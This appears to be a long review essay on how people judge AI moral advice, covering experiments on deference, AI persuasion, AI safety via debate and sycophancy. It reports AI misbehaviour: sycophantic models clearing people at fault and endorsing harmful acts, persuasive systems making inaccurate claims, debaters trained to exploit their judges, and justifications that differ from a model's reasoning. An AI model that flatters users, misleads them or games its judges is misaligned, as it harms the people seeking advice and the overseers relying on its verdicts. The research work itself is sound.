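Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg reports four studies in which AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. People often changed their decisions when the advice opposed them, and were more likely to do so if they found it helpful. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers, found that military cadets with some training in ethical decision-making were also open to influence. The study could not establish whether the cadets had come to trust the AI's moral judgement or were merely suggestible.

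These experiments don't show whether people are convinced by the reasons in the advice or simply adopt its recommendation. Philosophers who object to moral deference would worry much more about the latter.

### Everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate these explanations in three experiments with UK participants. The experiments used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, which are closer than trolley problems to what people ask chatbots about. In one conflict, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. Participants rated what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

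In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas with advice attributed either to ChatGPT-4o or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The experiment had too few participants to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The estimated difference between them was about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and that margin is nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The trolley experiments and Wolff's four studies strengthen the evidence for equal influence. Landes and colleagues also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment could not show whether the selfish advice had made people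 more selfish, the altruistic advice had made them less so, or both.

### Whether a bad record puts people off

The second experiment measured people's judgements before and after the advice and tested whether an adviser's past performance matters. Landes and colleagues told 490 people that they were helping to test an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants judged one of two dilemmas, about a laptop or a used car. They then asked AdviceAI two questions about problems someone might face and read its advice on another dilemma.

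The researchers instructed AdviceAI to give useless advice to half the participants. When one person asked how to handle teammates who were not doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. All participants then received normal advice on the dilemma they had started with and judged that dilemma again.

The participants noticed the difference, rating the useless version's first two answers at −33 on average and the useful version's at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. But their judgements moved by about the same amount after advice from either version. The table shows the average movement, calculated from the estimates in the paper.

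| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points towards altruism | 18 points towards selfishness |
| Useless | 11 points towards altruism | 18 points towards selfishness |

This result is more precise than the comparison between ChatGPT and the philosopher. Useful advisers moved the two groups apart by about 24 points. Given the margin of error, a bad record might have reduced this effect by about 5 points, but probably not much more.

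AdviceAI had no track record in Goldman's sense, because nobody had marked its answers as right or wrong. But anyone could see whether its first three answers were useful, which was easier to judge than a record of moral accuracy would be. Even so, the usefulness of those answers had no visible effect on whether people followed the next one.

Participants may have ignored AdviceAI's record because they were evaluating what it said about the laptop, which would be reasonable. A person who can judge an argument for herself does not need to know whether the speaker is usually sensible, because a good reason from an unreliable source is still a good reason.

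### Whether the reasons matter

Landes and colleagues tested this defence in their third experiment, with 663 people and only selfish advice. AdviceAI gave everyone useful answers at first. On the final dilemma, it gave a third of the participants the same reasons as before. It gave another third a recommendation without reasons, followed by a restatement of the situation, which made the text about as long. It gave the remaining third absurd reasons, including that laptops sold too cheaply might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

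If people had been evaluating the reasons, good reasons should have persuaded them more than no reasons. People given no reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that people given good reasons moved about 10 points, but chance could explain the difference. People given absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from the selfish option, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

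They conclude that people follow a "seems good enough" rule, deferring to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people and one sacrificial dilemma. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser.

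It seems fairly well established that people ignored the reasons, but less certain that they were deferring. Most people can think of a reason to take an extra $100 without help, and a bare recommendation may have reminded them of it or eased their guilt about a choice that already tempted them. In the terms of Landes's earlier paper, being reminded of a reason would count as inspiration, not deference. This kind of influence would also explain why selfish advice moved people more than altruistic advice in the second experiment, though people who already favour altruism also have less room to move towards it.

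The restatement of the situation was also not quite neutral. In the laptop dilemma, it called the uncle's offer "a financial transaction" and the online listing "a new opportunity", which makes a promise to a relative sound like a business matter. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would use a dilemma in which the decisive consideration is hard to think of. If the woman had not realised that her father might need the money for a care home, a chatbot that mentioned this might persuade her more than one that only told her to speak to her sisters.

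### Stated trust and actual reliance

People's ratings of advisers and advice did not predict how far they followed the advice in the experiments that measured both. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. They rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when its earlier answers had been useful, and they rated advice as better when it came with good reasons. None of these differences detectably changed how far the advice moved their judgements.

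The gap between ChatGPT and the philosopher is the easiest to explain, because trusting an adviser slightly less is no reason to ignore it. People may have trusted ChatGPT slightly less and followed its advice slightly less, by an amount too small for an experiment with 189 people to detect.

This cannot explain the result with AdviceAI. After its earlier answers, the two groups' ratings differed by 71 points on a 100-point scale. The gap narrowed to about 30 points after AdviceAI gave one sensible answer about the dilemma, so some participants may have decided that it was better than they had thought. But those who had seen the useless answers still rated it as less trustworthy and said they would be less willing to follow its advice, even though they had just followed it as much as the other participants had.

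The two measures most likely capture different judgements. When people are asked whether an adviser is trustworthy, their doubts about machines and their memory of potted plants come to mind, but when they have to answer a dilemma with a plausible recommendation in front of them, they think about the dilemma. This fits the Wharton results, in which people mostly chose the human expert when they had only the advisers to compare, and were far more evenly divided once they could read the advice.

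A survey showing that people distrust AI moral advice is weak evidence that they will not follow it. Participants in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues preferred a chatbot's moral reasoning to a student's, but soon afterwards said they were rather unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Distrust may still discourage people from asking, since the first group in the Wharton experiment chose AI only 27% of the time. However, it offers little protection to people who already have the chatbot's answer.

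Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could show people AI and human recommendations side by side and reveal the sources only after people have considered the arguments. They accept that this raises questions about manipulation. If Landes and colleagues are right, the method would also achieve less than it seems to, because hiding the source improves people's opinion of the advice more than it changes what they do with it.

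### Whether people choose well

These experiments show how people choose an adviser or react to one, but not whether they choose well, because the researchers had no established right answer to the dilemmas. Someone who moves 18 points towards selling the laptop online may have corrected an excessive sense of duty or been talked out of keeping a promise.

The researchers assigned the advice at random, and people moved towards it in both directions. If one option was right, some participants must have moved away from it, whichever option that was. So people were not good at accepting only correct advice, at least on these questions, and how much they benefited depended on the adviser. For example, suppose 60% of people would answer a yes-or-no question correctly on their own, and a fifth of everyone adopts whatever a chatbot says as long as it sounds sensible. Then 66% of people will end up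 with the correct answer if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and 54% will if it is right 30% of the time.

The participants also differ from people who seek advice, because they had not asked for help and were judging invented situations in which they had nothing at stake. The woman cares a great deal about her father and may read more carefully than someone earning a small fee for a survey. She may also follow a chatbot's advice more readily than they did, because she has already decided not to trust her own judgement. Landes and colleagues think people might be especially likely to defer on complicated questions, such as those in medical ethics. They did not test whether the effects last. The experiments used GPT-4o and older models, but people may react to newer ones in much the same way, because the bare recommendation in the third experiment worked without any eloquence.

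These results don't refute Goldman's account, because he was asking what could justify a novice's trust, and people can ignore good evidence. They do weaken the hope that novices will protect themselves by using that evidence. Participants recognized some of the signs on his list. When asked, they said that AdviceAI had given useless answers and that some recommendations came with better reasons, but they did not use these observations when they changed their minds. A reliable record of a chatbot's moral advice, if someone compiled one, might therefore affect which chatbot people choose without affecting how far they follow the one they are using.

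The results also raise a problem for Driver's idea that people can recognise moral experts by how convincing their explanations are. Participants rated advice that came with good reasons more highly and said it made them rethink more, but their judgements changed no more than those of people who received only a recommendation.

The only sign that changed people's judgements was an absurd reason, and current chatbots rarely give one. A person who rejects only what looks absurd will therefore accept almost all of their advice, including the mistakes.

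## Experiments on persuasion and debate: good arguments as a sign of expertise

Participants in those experiments mostly ignored the reasons given with moral advice. A more careful novice might use them, and Goldman described two ways to do so.

### Two ways of learning from an argument

The direct way is for the novice to see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. Suppose a chatbot points out that the father will need his savings for a care home, and the woman checks the fees against his bank balance. She then has her own reason to act and doesn't need to know whether the chatbot is an expert. Goldman thought novices could seldom do this, because they usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. The experts will also disagree about how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

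A novice can also use an argument indirectly, to judge the speaker. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to all of the other's evidence and gets none in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but superior knowledge would explain why only one expert has them, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman called this advantage in debate "dialectical superiority" and considered it a reasonable but inconclusive sign of expertise.

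He thought quick, smooth replies were a much weaker sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In a footnote he cited Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they did when the sophists taught rhetoric in ancient Greece and still do in courts where each side hires its own witnesses.

Suppose a novice knows that one of two speakers is an expert and the other a pretender. The expert wins 80% of exchanges with ordinary pretenders but only half of those with coached ones. If no pretenders are coached, the novice can be 80% confident that the winner is the expert. If half of them are coached, the figure falls to 65%, and if all of them are, it falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

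Chatbots are closest to the last case, because companies compete to sell assistants that people like using, and bad advisers are as polished as good ones.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people. In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

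The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted people's views compared with the control group, and how much more the AI systems shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
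| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but did not detectably improve their results. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

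In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would be of little help to the woman, because she would have decided whether to tell her sisters long before then.

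### Persuasive and wrong

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from the volume of text they produced. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems sent 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

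Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations across few groups, and another AI system did the fact-checking, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

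*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) controlled whether the AI was right. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the early conversations, some assistants were always right and others were always wrong.

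When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth gave assistants an advantage only if the participant was already very confident. Intuition often misleads people on the questions used, so the accurate assistant may do better on other questions. But like the participants without feedback, the woman won't be told afterwards which chatbot was right.

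### What fluency still shows

Many systems can argue persuasively for either side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories, and another in which they talked people into them. If a system would have argued as well for the opposite conclusion, the quality of its argument is not evidence of which conclusion is right.

Arguing well does show that the system knows the arguments, which makes it an expert in Goldman's weaker sense. A human who answers every objection about dementia and money has probably spent years on the subject, since such answers are hard to fake, but a chatbot can do the same for a position its user has just chosen.

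The woman could test this by asking the first chatbot for the best case for saying nothing to her sisters. If that case convinces her as much as the original advice did, she should stop counting the chatbot's persuasiveness as evidence. If one case is clearly weaker, the writer's skill can't explain the difference, because the same system wrote both, but the system's own leaning might. In experiments on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for the positions they already favoured. If that happened here, the weaker case would tell her little more than the chatbot's first answer did.

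### Debate as a way of judging experts

Making two systems argue against each other also holds skill constant. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

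In one of their examples, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about the passport problem or its solution, but can assess both once the systems mention them.

They also showed mathematically that debate can let a weak judge check claims far beyond its ability. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge cannot count them itself. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half, and so on. After 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check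 whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur Go player who watches two professionals play one game. The winner is probably the better player, although the amateur could not have evaluated the moves. Goldman's indirect way works well here because Go has rules and a score that an amateur can count.

Debate also needs evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues observe that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AI agents competed to convince it by revealing genuine pixels.

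Later researchers used written questions, with mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Debate helped the judge answer correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when nothing was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, first identified by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in 2020. A debater with the wrong answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short reply.

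### Judges' accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The newer experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims such as that homemade masks are less effective than surgical ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

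| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

People's judgments improved modestly after they heard both sides, but not after they heard only one. The final answers of Carro and colleagues' judges were right less than 60% of the time, partly because many of the judges started with false beliefs.

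Rahman and colleagues also found that a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of judges who had started with the right one 51% of the time, while an adviser arguing for the right answer changed the minds of judges who had started with the wrong one 75% of the time. True arguments therefore had an advantage, but a person who is equally likely to start right or wrong, and knows only that an adviser changed her mind, should be about 60% confident that her new answer is right.

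There is only weak evidence that asking a third chatbot to judge between two others would help a novice. Of the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges without planting beliefs in them, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved after a debate, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though chance might explain that.

Several human judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. The woman could similarly show both chatbots' answers to a few friends and ask each for an opinion before they talk to one another.

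### Why debate helps when it does

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined why debate helps. One AI model answered a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as if they were testimony.

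Letting the models answer each other made no measurable difference, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This counts against Goldman's indirect way, which depends on watching who answers objections better, but supports the direct way, since the judge gained by checking something it had overlooked. With only five pairings and no human judges, the result is suggestive at most, but it fits Rahman and colleagues' experiment, in which the debaters brought evidence from scientific articles that the judges had not read.

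It suggests that the woman should give each chatbot the other's advice and ask what is wrong with it. She should then check the objections she can, and not worry about which chatbot argues better.

### Debating moral questions

The researchers knew the right answers in all these experiments except the one on subjective questions, so they could tell that debate had helped. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* states that nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy on subjective questions. Anyone using debate on moral questions would have to assume that it works as it does on factual ones.

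Part of it probably carries over. The woman already has basic moral knowledge, but she may have missed a consideration that an opponent has every reason to mention. A chatbot arguing for silence would leave out the care home fees, and its opponent would raise them.

The claim about lies is less useful because both of her chatbots may be telling the truth. Her father has a right to his money and her brother has given years of work, and neither point refutes the other. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can choose correctly between any two destinations. Here that would mean assuming that the woman can weigh her brother's work against her sisters' right to know, but she consulted the chatbots because she could not. Dividing the question into smaller ones, as Alice and Bob did, also would not help if the chatbots differ only over how much each fact matters.

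The winner-takes-all format of debate also suits moral advice poorly, because a good adviser should often admit that the other side has a point, and a debater who does so risks losing. A debate between "tell your sisters" and "let it rest" might never produce a compromise, such as speaking to her brother first.

Training a system to win debates raises a further problem, because the system learns whatever convinces its judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which such training improved answers to mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In mathematics, researchers can detect the exploitation by comparing the judge's verdicts with the right answers. If debaters on family questions learned that judges favour whoever mentions a mother's tears, researchers would see only that the debaters had become more convincing.

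### Grading a moral argument

Researchers can test whether a moral argument survives challenge without deciding whether its conclusion is right. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* did this with nine models and 200 dilemmas chosen because they had no clearly preferred answer. After a model gave its verdict and reasons, a second model identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and turned that type's standard weak points into questions about the case. Two AI graders then marked the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

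Most models defended themselves well. GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus in fewer than 5%, but Llama 3.3 failed in 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. These results call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also the two graders. However, they agreed on whether an answer had failed about 90% of the time, and people decided the remaining cases.

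Models very rarely contradicted themselves. They usually lost marks by hedging or narrowing their claims under questioning, which left the original conclusion without enough support. A low mark is therefore not always a bad sign for a user. If a chatbot told the woman to inform her sisters and then, under questioning, said this would change if her father had agreed to the transfers, it might lose marks for that qualification, even though it was the most useful part of the advice.

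She can't learn much from high marks either. The test is designed so that opposite conclusions can score equally well, so both of her chatbots could pass. It would help her reject an adviser that contradicted itself or relied on false claims, which is useful even if few current models do so.

For the eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, was available, the study also compared their reasoning before each verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. On at least one dilemma in five, each model used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning. The reasoning also stood up to questions slightly better than the justifications. If the woman can check a chatbot's reasons for herself, it doesn't matter whether they produced its advice. But if she uses them to judge how well it thinks, she may be judging an explanation it put together afterwards.

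## Experiments on sycophancy: advisers that side with the user

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI systems which side to argue for. When people consult a chatbot about their own lives, it often takes their side without being told to. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user may be right.

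Suppose the woman told one chatbot that she could not bear to keep her brother's secret, and told the other that she dreaded splitting the family. If both were sycophantic, the first would praise her honesty and the second her tact. The two chatbots may therefore disagree only because she expressed different feelings to each.

### What approval is worth

When an adviser tends to side with the asker, as in the earlier "was I in the right?" example, its approval is weaker evidence than its criticism. How much weaker depends mainly on how often it approves of people who were wrong. The table compares a flattering adviser with a frank one, for a person who initially thinks they are equally likely to have been right or wrong.

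| Adviser | Approves of people who were right | Approves of people who were wrong | Chance the user was right, after approval | Chance the user was wrong, after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 90% | 70% | 56% | 75% |
| Frank adviser | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |

Both advisers approve of 90% of the people who were right, so someone who was right will usually hear the same answer from either. The advisers differ in what they tell people who were wrong, and a user who was right never sees those conversations.

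### How often chatbots clear people who were in the wrong

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ELEPHANT, a benchmark that estimates how often models approve of people who were wrong. They selected 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all with a top-voted comment that blamed the poster. Eight models cleared the poster in 42% of these cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top commenter replied that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

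These figures limit how strong a model's approval can be as evidence. If a model cleared everyone the forum considered blameless but also cleared 42% of the others, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. That would raise a 50% probability that the forum would consider the user blameless to 70%, which is the maximum for a model that clears 42% of the others. The maximum is 85% for the least sycophantic of the eight models and 61% for the most sycophantic.

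ELEPHANT also contains 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. One user had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and wanted to become less cautious. A human adviser told them that fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless.

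A larger study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found much the same. On average, the 11 models it tested cleared posters in 51% of the cases where the forum had blamed them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

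The forum's verdict is an uncertain standard. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected that highly rated online comments may not capture real social interactions, in which people also flatter one another. Cheng and her co-authors replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI systems as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline, and the result held when paid online workers replaced the forum. This is a fair reply, at least for users who want an outside opinion rather than comfort from a friend.

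### Clearing both sides

Another test depends much less on who was right. Researchers take a dispute, have each party describe it in turn, and count how often a model clears both. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues. If either was at fault, a model that clears both has made a mistake.

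Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of stories adapted from the forum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of the pairs through the API, the connection that software developers use, and in 43.0% on DeepSeek's consumer website. ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, cleared both parties about 24 percentage points more often on its consumer website than through the API.

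If exactly one party is at fault in each dispute, a chatbot that clears both parties in 43% of disputes must clear the party at fault at least 43% of the time. Its approval can then raise a 50% chance that the user is in the right to at most 70%. For a chatbot that clears both parties in 82.3% of disputes, the maximum is 55%. The models had to answer with one of two labels and no explanation, so they could not say that both people were partly to blame, as they might in an ordinary conversation.

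Klem and Peters also measured how often the models reassured users, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing. The table combines these three measures with the test on both sides.

| Model | Sycophantic answers through the API | Sycophantic answers on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
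| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These totals include some answers that were merely polite. Still, they suggest that published tests may understate sycophancy for ordinary users of three of the four systems. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

### Where sycophancy comes from

People tend to like being agreed with, so training a model on raters' comparisons of answers could reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues gave an early and influential version of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They analysed comparisons that Anthropic collected and found that matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so agreement was only one influence among several.

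Later work suggests that the pressure toward sycophancy depends on who compares the answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. They then calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
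|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Anthropic's data (paid workers imagining themselves as the user) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries, chosen for a study of differing values) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for unwarranted moral agreement was by far the strongest on Chatbot Arena, which is the closest of the three to a user rating a chatbot's answer in daily life. Overall, people who seemed less open to disagreement more strongly preferred validating answers. A developer who relies on such ratings therefore risks rewarding flattery most among people who don't want to hear that they are wrong.

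Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy mostly arises before models learn from preferences. They tested three small models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict text, then learn from curated examples of questions and answers, and then learn from preferences. The table gives the models' average sycophancy scores on parts of ELEPHANT, excluding the test on both sides.

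| Model | After learning to predict text | After learning from examples | After learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Almost all the increase came from the examples. Across these and six other comparisons, on factual questions and political or philosophical opinions, learning from preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

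This is good evidence that preference comparisons are not the only cause of sycophancy, or always the main one. It does not rule them out as a cause in commercial chatbots, which are much larger and whose developers can also learn from millions of users' reactions. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the public complained that it was too flattering. People's liking for agreement could also influence the training examples, if whoever writes or selects them favours warm and approving answers.

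Information about the user adds to the effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, but a long neutral text slightly lowered it. A chatbot that remembers the woman's earlier complaints about her brother may therefore be more likely to take her side.

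### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

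Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
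| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to these judgements.

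People also rated answers from the adviser that approved of them 9–15% higher in quality, trusted that adviser 6–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. So people in these experiments put more trust in the adviser that was more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected.

These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, the disapproving version condemned everybody, including people who may have done nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral adviser and say people often took neutral answers as quiet approval.

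Experiments that included a neutral adviser found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or use no AI. Users of the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, though they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. In a separate preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI instead of a neutral one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the earlier results, that flattery turns people against whoever they are quarrelling with.

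After three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They also came closer to being as willing to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. When 500 other people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

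*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises other experiments, which found that agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. The evidence that people like sycophantic advisers is stronger than the evidence that one conversation with them does much harm compared with a neutral adviser.

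### Why users seldom notice

A person who thinks she was right will see an approving answer as correct, whether or not she was. Approval alone therefore gives her no reason for suspicion, and the flattery shows up only when someone compares many people's conversations.

Sycophancy may also show up in what an answer leaves out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If a chatbot reassured the woman that she was right to keep quiet and never mentioned her father, she would have to think of him herself to notice the omission. Flattery can also involve disagreement. When someone says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

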